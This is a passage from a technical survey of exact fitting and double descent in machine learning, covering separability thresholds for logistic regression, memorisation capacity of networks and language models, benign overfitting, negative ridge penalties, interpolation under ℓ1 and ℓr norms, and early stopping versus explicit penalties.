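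Cover also calculated how often the separating planes disagree about a new input, assuming that every separable labeling is equally likely. For large d, they almost always disagree up to n = 2d. Beyond that, the probability of disagreement is 1/(n/d − 1), which is a half at n = 3d and a tenth at n = 11d. So the predictions become determined gradually, without a sharp threshold like the one for uniqueness in regression.

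### Labels that carry signal

Labels that depend on the inputs are easier to separate than random ones. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, locate the threshold for Gaussian inputs when the probability that y = 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀβ⋆)). The result depends on β⋆ only through γ, the standard deviation of xᵀβ⋆:

d/n = minimum over t of E[(tV − G)₊²]

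Here V is y·xᵀβ⋆/γ for a random sample, and G is an independent standard Gaussian variable.

The formula follows from rotating the inputs so that a single direction carries all the signal. The other d − 1 directions contain no information about the labels, so they generate a random subspace in the space of samples. The data are separable if this subspace contains a non-zero vector that becomes non-negative when some multiple of the signal's contribution is added. Such vectors form a cone, and the right-hand side is one minus its statistical dimension per sample. Solving the formula numerically gives these thresholds:

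| Signal strength γ | Labels agreeing with the sign of xᵀβ⋆ | Separability threshold n/d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 67% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 78% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 89% | 5.4 |
| → ∞ | 100% | infinite |

The threshold for fitting the same labels exactly with squared loss is n/d = 1 in every row.

Unequal classes also raise the threshold if the model has an intercept. When 90% of the labels belong to one class and the labels don't depend on the inputs, Candès and Sur's formula gives n/d ≈ 3.9. In their simulations with 4,000 samples, the data were always separable for n/d below about 3.6 and never separable above about 4.2. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other models of binary labels and to elliptically distributed inputs.

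As in regression, more data can make predictions worse. In an example from *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019), the model uses about 40% of the available inputs. Its test error is higher when there are as many samples as available inputs than when there are a third as many. The larger sample has n/d = 2.5, which is near the separability threshold for moderate signals.

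### The vanishing penalty without a minimiser

On separable data, the logistic loss Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢxᵢᵀβ)) has no minimiser. With a penalty λ‖β‖², the norm of the solution therefore grows without bound as λ → 0+, as in the earlier one-sample example. The solution's direction converges to the maximum-margin direction.

The margin of a unit direction u is the smallest value of yᵢxᵢᵀu over the samples. At a large norm r, a direction with margin m has a loss of at most n·exp(−rm), while one with a smaller margin m′ has a loss of at least about exp(−rm′). As r grows, the second loss becomes larger than the first, however small the difference between the margins. Since the penalised solution has the lowest loss among all vectors of the same norm, its direction must approach the one with the largest margin.

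Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, prove a general condition on the loss under which the regularised solution converges in direction to a maximum-margin separator as the penalty vanishes. In *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (2004), they show that an ℓ1 penalty leads to a different separator from an ℓ2 penalty, because each maximises the margin relative to its own norm. For the single input (1, 2) with label 1, the ℓ2 limit has direction (1, 2) and the ℓ1 limit has direction (0, 1), the same directions as the two minimum-norm interpolators. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) notes that a fixed positive penalty does not generally give the maximum-margin direction.

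Minimising ‖β‖ subject to yᵢxᵢᵀβ ≥ 1 for every sample also gives the maximum-margin direction. The minimum-norm interpolator of the labels must satisfy the stricter condition yᵢxᵢᵀβ = 1, which can change the classifier. Suppose the input (1, 0) has label 1 and the input (−3, −1) has label −1. The interpolator is (1, −2), while the maximum-margin solution is (1, 0), and they assign the new input (1, 1) to opposite classes. The two solutions coincide if every sample lies exactly on the margin, and Liu and Xia cite earlier work that identified high-dimensional Gaussian settings where this happens.

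Unlike the logistic loss, the hinge loss, Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢxᵢᵀβ), can reach zero at a finite β. The general argument for vanishing penalties therefore applies, and the penalised solution converges to the maximum-margin vector itself. Because the hinge loss has finitely many linear pieces, Shen and colleagues' result on exact regularisation implies that a small enough positive λ already gives this vector.

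With logistic loss, the choice of test metric also matters, because a rising test loss does not imply a rising error rate. As the norm grows, the loss on any misclassified new input grows without bound, even though the proportion of misclassified inputs levels off.

### How many parameters can fit arbitrary labels?

Some neural networks can fit far more labels than they have parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) constructs networks that fit any n labels with √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound comes from the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which a model can produce every possible labeling. Networks of step functions need more parameters, about n/log n even for the most favourable set of inputs, according to *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (2020).

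The √n result requires the inputs to be well separated. Without that assumption, a network needs at least (n − 1)/2 parameters, as *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) recounts. The construction also needs extremely precise weights. A million random binary labels contain a million bits, so a network with 1,000 weights would have to store about 1,000 bits in each, whereas training software usually keeps 16 or 32 bits per weight.

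Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, show that ordinary parameter counting is again roughly right when the weights are limited in size. A two-layer network with m hidden units has md first-layer weights. If the weights are not too large and the margin is not too small, the network can fit n random binary labels only if n is at most of order md log d.

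Montanari and Zhong also study the tangent-kernel regime, in which the weights move so little during training that the output is nearly linear in their changes. The network then acts as linear regression with one feature per weight, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. If training changes only the first layer, with d inputs and m neurons, there are md features, so the network cannot fit arbitrary labels exactly once the number of training examples n exceeds md. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, they prove that exact fits exist for n up to md divided by a power of log(md). In their simulations with d = 20, the training error vanished and the test error peaked close to n = md.

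Gradient descent finds these fits if the initial weights are suitably scaled. Earlier proofs had required md to be of order n². Outside this regime, an exact fit may exist without training being able to find it. Montanari and Zhong describe a known construction of an exact ReLU fit with about 4n/d hidden units, but they think gradient-based training is unlikely to find it.

Each sample may also impose more than one equation. With squared loss and K outputs for each of n samples, *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) places the threshold near Kn parameters. For 50,000 images in ten classes, that is 500,000 parameters. If some parameters are redundant, the network needs more to reach the threshold, as in linear regression.

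### Thresholds defined by training

In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the threshold in terms of the training procedure instead of the parameter count. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes their measure, effective model complexity, as the largest number of samples on which a procedure reaches nearly zero training error on average. The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the training time, so training the same network for longer can raise its threshold.

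Their experiments included ResNet18 image classifiers of various widths, trained for up to 4,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 images with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. Label noise moved the threshold towards larger models. It also raised the peak in test error, as *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) recounts.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) helps explain the shift. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 fit mostly the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones. The networks fit both only as their size approached the threshold. The number of samples a network can fit therefore depends on how many of them follow a pattern it can learn.

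A peak in test error is not always good evidence for a threshold. In their MNIST experiments, Belkin and colleagues changed the initialisation at a certain network size. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) points out that the second descent begins exactly at that size, so the change in initialisation may have caused it.

### Bits per parameter in language models

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity in bits instead of samples. They trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture for a million steps on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence therefore contains 704 bits, and learning one does not help to predict another. They calculated the amount memorised as the information in the dataset minus the number of bits needed to encode it using the trained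 model's predictions. As the dataset grew, this amount levelled off, and they took its maximum as the capacity.

For 16 models with up to 6.9 million parameters, the paper's table gives an average of 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision, slightly below the headline figure of 3.6, with individual values from 2.86 to 3.94. Training at 32-bit precision raised the average to only 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not store data. One passage gives a total of about 3.6 million bits for a model with 8 million parameters, which is less than half a bit per parameter. This is probably an error, since the table gives 25 million bits for the model with 6.9 million parameters.

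The capacity of that 6.9-million-parameter model equals about 36,000 random sequences. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, the test loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell once it exceeded it. They found the same pattern on web text, using a reference model to estimate its information content. They suggest that a model without room to store each sample has to share information between samples, and so begins to generalise. That cannot explain the fall on random sequences, which have nothing in common, so the model can improve on them only by becoming less confident in its wrong predictions.

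Large language models are usually trained far beyond this threshold. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which at 3.6 bits per parameter is more than 500 tokens for every bit the model could store. This may be one reason studies of language-model scaling generally do not show double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests another reason, that common practices such as early stopping remove the peak.

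### Model, data or optimiser?

The threshold scales with the number of parameters in these experiments, but the number of bits per parameter is not universal. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) used a similar method and measured about 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the figure from Morris and colleagues. Song and Ye's transformers had two layers and memorised one random label per input instead of whole sequences.

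Training time accounts for some of the variation. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites measurements of 2 bits per parameter when a model sees each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it sees each fact 100 times. Song and Ye find that the time needed to memorise random labels grows exponentially with the fraction of capacity the labels occupy. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data for labels that fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 for labels that fill half. An experimenter who stopped after 1,000 passes would place the threshold at about 40% of capacity.

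Earlier training can also affect the threshold. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), transformers already trained to memorise random sequences needed fewer presentations to memorise new ones. With a limited training budget, two networks of the same size but with different earlier training could therefore have different thresholds on the same data.

The capacity of a network measured on random labels does not determine when it will fit structured ones. Song and Ye also trained their models on division modulo a prime number. For several primes, the smallest models to reach near-perfect training and test accuracy were slightly smaller than the estimated size needed to memorise the training labels. Some models with enough capacity to memorise the labels learned the general rule without memorising first, because they learned the rule faster.

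The optimiser can also affect the peak without changing which exact fits exist. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with an approximate Bayesian method that averages the predictions of many sampled networks. Only gradient descent produced a pronounced peak. With random labels in ten classes, gradient descent's test loss at the peak was about four times that of the averaged predictions, which stayed near the loss of uniform guessing. Martin and colleagues compare the peak in quadratic networks with a calculated threshold, and the two appear to coincide. Huang and Deng note that deep nonlinear networks still lack a complete theory of this kind.

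## When does removing the penalty entirely give better predictions?

Reducing the ridge penalty to its limit λ → 0+ can give predictions as good as any positive penalty, or better, if many low-variance inputs already shrink the fit. But some positive penalty always gives better predictions than the limit if the labels are noisy, the inputs have equal variance, and the true coefficients β⋆ favour no direction. For some other norms, an exact fit can also give better predictions than a nearly exact one. The outcome depends on the noise, the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance, and how well the norm matches the signal.

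### The case for a positive penalty

Take uncorrelated inputs with variance one. Along a direction with singular value s, the squared component of β⋆ averages ‖β⋆‖²/d, and the expected squared error of the ridge solution is

[λ²‖β⋆‖²/d + σ²s²] / (s² + λ)²

The first term is lost signal and the second is amplified noise. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = dσ²/‖β⋆‖²

This value does not depend on s, so the same penalty is best for every direction. It also does not depend on the number of samples.

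In the earlier worked example, with d = 1,000, σ² = 0.25 and ‖β⋆‖² = 1, the best penalty is λ = 250. It lowers the excess risk from 0.75 to 0.64 at n = 500, and from 27.5 to 0.39 at n = 990, close to the error peak. At n = 100 the reduction is under 0.01, because nearly all the error comes from signal in the null space, which no ridge penalty can recover. With noiseless labels the formula gives λ = 0, so the limit of vanishing penalty is the best ridge solution.

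Hastie and colleagues prove that, in the high-dimensional limit, correlated inputs do not change the sign of the best penalty as long as β⋆ points in a random direction. The result holds for any well-behaved covariance.

### Weak inputs already act as a penalty

Real signals may not point in a random direction. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of their genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validation selected a clearly positive λ. With all 3,116 genes, the error was lowest at the smallest λ tried for five of the ten measurements, and for four others the limit λ → 0 was almost as good as the best penalty.

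Their explanation is that a large number of weak inputs does the work of a ridge penalty. Suppose an analyst adds q columns of pure random numbers to X, each entry with mean zero and variance λ/q, and then takes the ℓ2 minimum-norm interpolator. The solution depends on the matrix XXᵀ, to which the new columns add the matrix of their own inner products. As q grows, the law of large numbers turns that matrix into λI. The coefficients of the original inputs therefore tend to

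Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

which is the ridge solution. The random columns make no difference to predictions in the limit, because their many tiny contributions average out. In a simulation with 64 samples and 50 original inputs, about 200 random columns were enough to come very close to the best ridge fit.

The added columns let the enlarged model fit the training labels exactly, even though its useful part behaves like a penalised fit. If these weak inputs already shrink the useful part too much, a positive λ makes the predictions worse and the best penalty is negative.

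Kobak and colleagues show this with inputs that all have the same pairwise correlation and the same true coefficient. For d = 1,000, the covariance has one eigenvalue of 101, whose direction carries the whole signal, and 999 eigenvalues of 1. With 64 samples, a noise variance of 1 and a signal variance of 10, the weak directions act like a penalty of nearly 1,000 on the strong one. By a rough calculation, this removes about 13% of the signal and adds about 0.17 to the excess risk, while fitting noise in the weak directions adds only about 0.07. The best λ in the simulation was −150, and it was negative whenever d exceeded about 600.

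When n < d and the ridge penalty λ is negative, the penalised objective has no minimum, since coefficients can grow along the null space without changing the loss. The formula above still gives an estimate if λ is greater than minus the smallest squared singular value of X. This estimate overshoots the training labels instead of undershooting them as it would with a positive penalty. Along a direction with s² = 1,000, a penalty of −150 makes the fitted values about 18% too large. So the best ridge estimate in this example does not interpolate, although the interpolator beats every positive penalty.

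The same paper reports a test on handwritten digits with 64 training images and 2,000 random nonlinear features. The best λ was about −80, averaged over the 80 of 100 training sets in which every squared singular value exceeded 100. In the other 20 sets, the error diverged at negative penalties that cancelled a squared singular value, so a negative penalty chosen for typical data can fail badly on some training sets.

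### Benign overfitting

Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and its excess risk still tends to zero as the problem grows. Bartlett and colleagues characterise when this happens for the ℓ2 minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression. They distinguish a few strong directions, in which the data determine the coefficients, from a very large number of weak ones, which absorb the noise.

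Order the eigenvalues of the covariance from largest to smallest, ν₁ ≥ ν₂ ≥ …, and call the first k directions strong. Two effective ranks describe the rest:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} νᵢ) / ν_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} νᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} νᵢ²

Both equal the number of weak directions if these have equal variances, and are smaller if a few dominate. The right k is the smallest for which r_k is at least some constant multiple of n. With this k, the weak directions together act much like a ridge penalty of size T = Σ_{i>k} νᵢ.

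Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, restate the conditions for the ℓ2 norm. In squared form, the excess risk tends to zero if these four quantities do:

- σ²k/n, the noise that the strong directions pick up
- σ²n/R_k, the noise that the weak directions absorb
- T/n times the squared length of β⋆ in the strong directions, which bounds the signal lost to the implicit penalty
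- the variance of the signal in the weak directions, nearly all of which the fit misses.

In this example, there are 1,000 samples, and ten strong directions, each with variance one, carry the whole signal. We set ‖β⋆‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and give all the weak directions the same variance. The limiting formulas for correlated inputs give the following values.

| Weak directions | Variance of each | Implicit penalty T | Missed signal | Amplified noise | Excess risk |
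|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.252 | 0.003 | 0.255 |

With 100,000 very weak directions, the model fits every noisy label, yet its excess risk is only 2% of the noise variance. With 2,000, each direction absorbs too much noise, and a positive penalty of λ = 50 would lower the excess risk from 0.25 to about 0.009. When the 100,000 weak directions each have a variance of 0.01, the implicit penalty is as large as the number of samples and halves the useful coefficients. A negative penalty of λ = −500 would then cut the excess risk by about half, to 0.12.

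Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, prove error bounds that cover such cases for any covariance. They also identify when a small or negative penalty is enough for a low error.

A penalty can improve predictions even when an exact fit is benign. Even in the most favourable case in the table, a penalty of λ = 20 would lower the excess risk from 0.0051 to 0.0035. The theory guarantees that an exact fit does little harm, but not that removing the penalty improves predictions.

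The required spectrum is also unusual. If infinitely many eigenvalues decay as a power law, νᵢ = i⁻ᵃ with a > 1, then r_k is about k/(a − 1), which reaches n only when k is proportional to n. The ratio k/n therefore does not vanish, and the noise contributes a fixed fraction of σ² at every sample size. Bartlett and colleagues find that benign overfitting occurs for a much narrower range of covariances in infinite dimensions than in finite dimensions that grow faster than n.

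*Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) finds similar conditions when a ridge solution is used to classify data into two classes. If no training labels are flipped, the bounds show no benefit, in a certain sense, from raising the penalty once the weak directions have a high effective rank, and the best penalty can again be negative.

### How much noise the best method fits

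In high dimensions, it can be far too early to stop improving the fit once the training error falls to the noise level, although this is a common rule of thumb. In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) ask how well any method can predict if its mean squared training error must stay above a given value. They assume n < d, with d/n fixed in the limit, and a β⋆ of length one with no preferred direction.

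For uncorrelated inputs, optimal prediction requires a training error of at most about

σ⁴/(1 − n/d)

when the noise is small. This is far below σ², the error that the true coefficients themselves would leave. Above a constant multiple of σ⁴, the excess risk rises at least in proportion to the training error.

The σ⁴ follows from the ridge formula. The best penalty is λ = dσ² and the squared singular values are of order d, so the fit leaves a fraction of each label component unexplained, roughly in proportion to σ². The labels have a typical size near one, so the squared residual is roughly proportional to σ⁴. A larger penalty would leave more noise unfitted, but the added error from shrinking the signal would outweigh the reduction in error from noise.

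With n = 500, d = 1,000 and σ² = 0.01, the best ridge solution has a mean squared training error of about 0.0002, or 2% of the noise variance. Its excess risk is 0.5096, compared with 0.5100 for the exact fit. With σ² = 0.25, the best ridge solution has a training error of 0.070, or 28% of the noise variance, and the exact fit is more clearly worse.

So Cheng and colleagues show that fitting most of the noise is necessary, but exact interpolation still adds a little prediction error. The increase is about σ⁴(n/d)/(1 − n/d)³ for small σ², which becomes negligible as the noise vanishes. Every method with a training error above a second threshold, also of order σ⁴, predicts worse than the exact fit.

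The result holds for all methods whose estimates are linear in the labels, including ridge regression and the ℓ2 interpolator. If β⋆ and the noise are Gaussian, it holds for essentially any method. A version for correlated inputs requires the covariance eigenvalues to stay within a fixed ratio of one another, so it does not cover the very uneven spectra that make overfitting benign. It also concerns problems in which even the best method misses much of the signal, as the excess risk of 0.51 shows.

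### Exact fits to noisy labels under other norms

The ℓ2 interpolator handles noise well in high dimensions because it spreads the noise over all d coefficients. However, when the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and d is much larger than n, it loses almost the whole signal. The ℓ1 interpolator can recover a sparse signal from few noiseless samples, but it handles noise less well because it has at most n non-zero coefficients to spread the noise over.

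Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, prove that for Gaussian inputs and a sufficiently sparse β⋆, its excess risk is

σ²/log(d/n)

up to a relative error of order 1/√log(d/n). The theorem requires d to be larger than n by at least a factor of order (log n)², but not exponentially large in a power of n. The error therefore tends to zero as d/n grows, which refuted a conjecture by Chinot and colleagues that it would not.

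The decline is very slow. With n = 400 and d = 20,000, the formula gives 0.26σ². Raising d to 400 million would lower this only to 0.07σ². Extra columns help because the columns that best match the noise by chance then match it more closely, but this match improves only like the square root of the logarithm of the number of columns. A well-tuned lasso does much better. For a signal with k non-zero coefficients, its error is of order σ²k log(d/k)/n, which falls as the sample grows.

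The ℓ2 interpolator has an excess risk of about 0.98 + 0.02σ² for the same n and d and a signal with ‖β⋆‖² = 1. The ℓ1 interpolator is therefore better for a sparse signal unless the noise variance is more than about four times the signal variance. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a helpful bias towards sparse solutions and sensitivity to noise.

Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2 can improve on both. Adamczak and colleagues recount a result from 2022 by Donhauser and colleagues for the ℓr norm with 1 < r < 2, Gaussian inputs and a β⋆ with one non-zero entry. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess risk is the larger of

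d^(2r−2)/nʳ and n/d

The first expression measures the error in recovering the signal, and the second measures the effect of noise. If d = n², the error falls like n^(−0.4) for r = 1.2 and like n^(−0.7) for r = 1.1. Both eventually become smaller than the 1/log n error of the ℓ1 norm. For r = 4/3, the bound no longer tends to zero.

Moving r closer to 1 reduces the signal term but increases the noise term. Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *The Role of 2-Uniform Convexity*, show that for Gaussian inputs the noise term is n/d multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially in 1/(r − 1). The best r is therefore slightly above 1 and approaches 1 extremely slowly as d grows. With d close to n² and r − 1 of order 1/log log d, the error is within logarithmic factors of σ²/n. They also prove upper bounds for many non-Gaussian inputs, including random signs, whereas earlier work on these norms required Gaussian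 data.

Kur and Bizeul also bound the error for more general norms whose unit balls are sufficiently round, meaning that the midpoint of two distant points on the surface lies well inside the ball. The directions in which the ball is stretched also matter, so Kur and Pathak consider Gaussian inputs and norms in isotropic position, where a random point of the unit ball has uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. For these norms, they bound how much the interpolator shrinks the true signal. They also give a second proof of the σ²/log(d/n) rate from the geometry of the random polytope whose corners are the columns of X and their negatives.

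Replacing a norm with one that is always within a constant factor of it can greatly change the interpolator's prediction error. If r = 1 + C/log d for a constant C, the ℓr norm of any vector is within a factor of about e^C of its ℓ1 norm. Yet when d is at least n^(1+γ) for some γ > 0, Kur and Bizeul find that, for a suitable C, the error due to noise falls like a power of n, rather than like 1/log(d/n) as it does with the ℓ1 norm.

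Adamczak and colleagues extend the idea of strong and weak inputs to every ℓr norm with 1 < r < ∞, without assuming Gaussian data. For 1 < r ≤ 2 and independent inputs of unequal variance, their conditions match the four above, with different measures of effective rank and of the implicit penalty. If there are m weak inputs of equal variance v, the effective rank is still of order m, but the implicit penalty changes from mv to about

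m^(2−2/r) v

In the worked case with 100,000 weak inputs of variance 0.01, the penalty is 1,000 for r = 2 but only about 22 for r = 1.5, apart from constants that depend on r. If a single strong input carries the signal, the ℓ1.5 interpolator should keep most of the signal that the ℓ2 interpolator loses, while still spreading the noise widely.

### The last step to an exact fit

Kur and colleagues directly test whether the exact fit predicts better than a fit that stops just short of it, which these error rates do not show. They use the square-root loss, for which every λ below a critical value gives the exact fit, and raise λ slightly above that value. They then divide the change in prediction error by the change in training error. A positive ratio means that the last step to an exact fit improves predictions.

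For the ℓ2 norm with n < d, the ratio is negative when the labels are noisy and zero when they are noiseless. Their formulas give the whole path for the earlier worked example at n = 500, where the exact fit has an excess risk of 0.75. Allowing a root-mean-square training error of 0.09 lowers the excess risk to 0.68. The best fit on the path has an excess risk of 0.64 and a training error of 0.26, and it is the ridge solution with λ = 250.

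For the ℓ1 norm, reducing a small penalty to zero also makes predictions worse when there is noise, whatever the distribution of the coefficients, as long as they are not all zero. This is consistent with the result of Wang and colleagues, since an error can tend to zero and still be larger than necessary. Without noise, removing the small penalty can improve predictions, most strongly at the recovery threshold.

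Between the two norms (1 < r < 2), removing the last of the penalty can improve predictions even with some noise. Kur and colleagues prove this for d much larger than n and β⋆ with few non-zero entries compared with n. The benefit grows as r falls towards 1 and as β⋆ becomes sparser. For r = 1.5 and non-zero coefficients of equal size, a numerical solution of their limiting formula gives a benefit up to about 0.89n non-zero coefficients, beyond which removing the last of the penalty makes predictions worse. Simulations with n = 1,000, d = 5,000 and σ = 0.1 closely followed the predicted curves.

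The theorem holds for any fixed noise variance, but its scaling sets the signal variance to d/n, so the signal becomes arbitrarily strong relative to the noise as d/n grows. In the simulations, the noise variance was only 0.2% of the signal variance. The result therefore supports exact fitting when the noise is weak and the signal is sparse, but does not show what happens at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio.

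If the coefficients are Gaussian, and so have no sparse structure, removing the penalty entirely makes predictions worse whenever 1 ≤ r < 2. This is true even without noise, because a norm that favours sparse vectors distorts a signal that is not sparse.

### A small change of norm with a large effect

The match between norm and signal can matter even when the training error is zero throughout. The example by Kur and colleagues that blends the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms shows how. The labels are noiseless, d is much larger than n, and β⋆ has about k = n/(2 log(d/n)) non-zero entries, each 1 or −1. The norm of β is the cheapest way to split it into two parts, u and v, at a cost of

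‖u‖₁ + (d/κ)‖v‖_∞ / √(π log(d/n))

where κ is an adjustable constant.

Two natural vectors fit the data. One is β⋆, which has a penalty of k when it all goes into u. The other is a flat vector, with d tiny coefficients of nearly equal size and suitable signs. For Gaussian inputs, the smallest coefficient size that fits the labels is about √(πkn/2)/d, and putting this vector into v gives a penalty of k/κ. So β⋆ has the smaller penalty if κ < 1, and the flat vector does if κ > 1.

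The flat vector is useless for prediction because its squared length is only about 1.6n/d times that of β⋆, so its predictions on new inputs are close to zero. Kur and colleagues prove that, as n and d/n grow, the jump from recovering β⋆ to doing no better than predicting zero occurs at κ = 1. The norms for κ = 0.99 and κ = 1.01 differ by at most about 2% on any vector.

The switch is at κ = 1 only because of the number of non-zero entries chosen for the example. By the same comparison, a signal with a quarter as many would move the switch to κ = 2. Choosing a safe κ therefore requires knowing roughly how sparse the signal is, and the training error provides no information about that.

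## Does training without a penalty reach the same solution?

Gradient descent on a linear model reaches the ℓ2 minimum-norm interpolator without a penalty if all the coefficients start at zero. From other starting points, or in networks whose weights multiply one another, it usually reaches a different exact fit. A tiny penalty λ can remove this dependence on the starting point, but only after a training time of order 1/λ.

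### Linear regression from zero

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the coefficients a short distance in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. For squared loss and step size h, the update is

β_{k+1} = β_k + 2h Xᵀ(y − Xβ_k)

Each step adds a combination of the rows of X, so if β₀ = 0, every later β_k is also a combination of rows. Along a direction with singular value s > 0, each step multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − 2hs². If h is below 1/s_max², where s_max is the largest singular value, this factor lies between −1 and 1 and the coefficients converge.

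When n < d and the rows are independent, the limit fits the data exactly. Exact fits differ only in their null component, and the limit has no null component, so it is the minimum-norm interpolator. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few randomly chosen samples at each step, also adds only multiples of rows. If it starts from zero and converges to an exact fit, that fit is also the minimum-norm interpolator.

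From any other starting point β₀, training never changes the null component of β₀, so it ends at the minimum-norm interpolator plus that component. This sum is the interpolator closest to β₀. In the example b₁ + 2b₂ = 5, the points (4, −2) and (0, 0) both predict 0 for the training input, but training leads from (4, −2) to (5, 0) and from (0, 0) to (1, 2).

A random start can therefore make predictions worse. In the worked example with d = 1,000, n = 500 and σ² = 0.25, if β₀ has length 1 and a random direction, half of its squared length lies in the null space on average, which raises the excess risk from 0.75 to 1.25. If n ≥ d and the columns are linearly independent, the null space contains only zero, so the start has no effect on the limit.

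### Stopping early instead of adding a penalty

As the step size shrinks, gradient descent approaches a continuous path called gradient flow. Starting from zero, the coefficient along a direction with singular value s has reached the fraction 1 − e^(−2s²t) of its limit at time t. The corresponding fraction for ridge regression is s²/(s² + λ). For small s the two agree if

λ = 1/(2t)

At t = 50 and λ = 0.01, the solution's component along a direction with s = 0.1 has reached 63% of its limit under gradient flow and 50% under ridge regression.

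Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, prove that this difference has a limited effect. For every data matrix, β⋆ and stopping time, gradient flow's expected squared coefficient error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with the matching penalty. (They scale the loss differently, so their matching rule is λ = 1/t.) For the proof, let x = 2s²t. Gradient flow misses a fraction e^(−x) of the signal, which is never more than ridge misses. It fits a fraction 1 − e^(−x) of the noise, which is at most 1.30 times what ridge fits, and squaring 1.30 gives 1.69.

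If β⋆ has no preferred direction, the average error at the best stopping time is between 1 and 1.22 times that at the best ridge penalty. In a simulation by Ali and colleagues with n = 500 and d = 1,000, the two errors differed by 0.4%. Early stopping therefore removes the double descent peak much as a penalty does. At n = 990 in the worked example, the excess risk at the best stopping time is below 0.5 by this bound, compared with 27.5 for the exact fit.

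### When training to an exact fit is best

Label noise does not always make early stopping worthwhile. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, study kernel regression on labels of 1 and −1. A fraction ε of the labels is random, and the rest follow the sign of a linear function. When n and d grow in proportion, and apart from a term that does not affect the errors, the kernel matrix is proportional to

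XXᵀ + dψI

where ψ is the strength of the kernel's nonlinear part relative to its linear part. The nonlinear part lets the model fit every label. It also acts on the linear part like a ridge penalty of size dψ, as the weak inputs did in the earlier examples of benign overfitting.

They show that the test error keeps falling until the fit is exact if

ψ ≥ π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

and that stopping earlier is better otherwise. The boundary does not depend on n/d or on the size of the initial coefficients. Its right-hand side is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and 5.3 when half are.

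The earlier formula for the best ridge penalty, dσ²/‖β⋆‖², explains this boundary. If σ² is the variance of the part of the labels that no linear function can predict, and ‖β⋆‖² is the variance of the part that the best linear function predicts, then σ²/‖β⋆‖² equals the right-hand side. Training to an exact fit is therefore best when the kernel's built-in penalty is at least as strong as the best ridge penalty. When the two are equal, the exact fit has the lowest test error that any kernel in this family reaches at any training time. When the built-in penalty is too weak, early stopping helps, but an explicit penalty helps more because it can add exactly the missing amount.

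The gain from early stopping can be small. For a kernel with ψ ≈ 1.9, early stopping helps once more than 26% of the labels are random, but it lowers the error rate by less than half a percentage point in most of the plotted cases.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained image classifiers on 5,600 pictures of cats and dogs, plus 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. Shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the car labels. Large, deep networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting all the random labels. The kernel theory shows that this is possible but does not explain how these networks acquire a suitable representation.

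### How parameterisation changes the norm

A diagonal linear network is a linear model in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares, βᵢ = aᵢ² − cᵢ², and the trained parameters are aᵢ and cᵢ. It can make the same predictions as linear regression, but gradient flow on aᵢ and cᵢ generally leads to a different interpolator than gradient flow on β. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) derive which interpolator the network reaches.

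Let every aᵢ and cᵢ start at ω, so that β starts at zero. The slope of the loss in aᵢ is 2aᵢ times its slope in βᵢ, and the slope in cᵢ is −2cᵢ times the same quantity. Each weight therefore grows or shrinks exponentially, which gives

βᵢ = 2ω² sinh(zᵢ)

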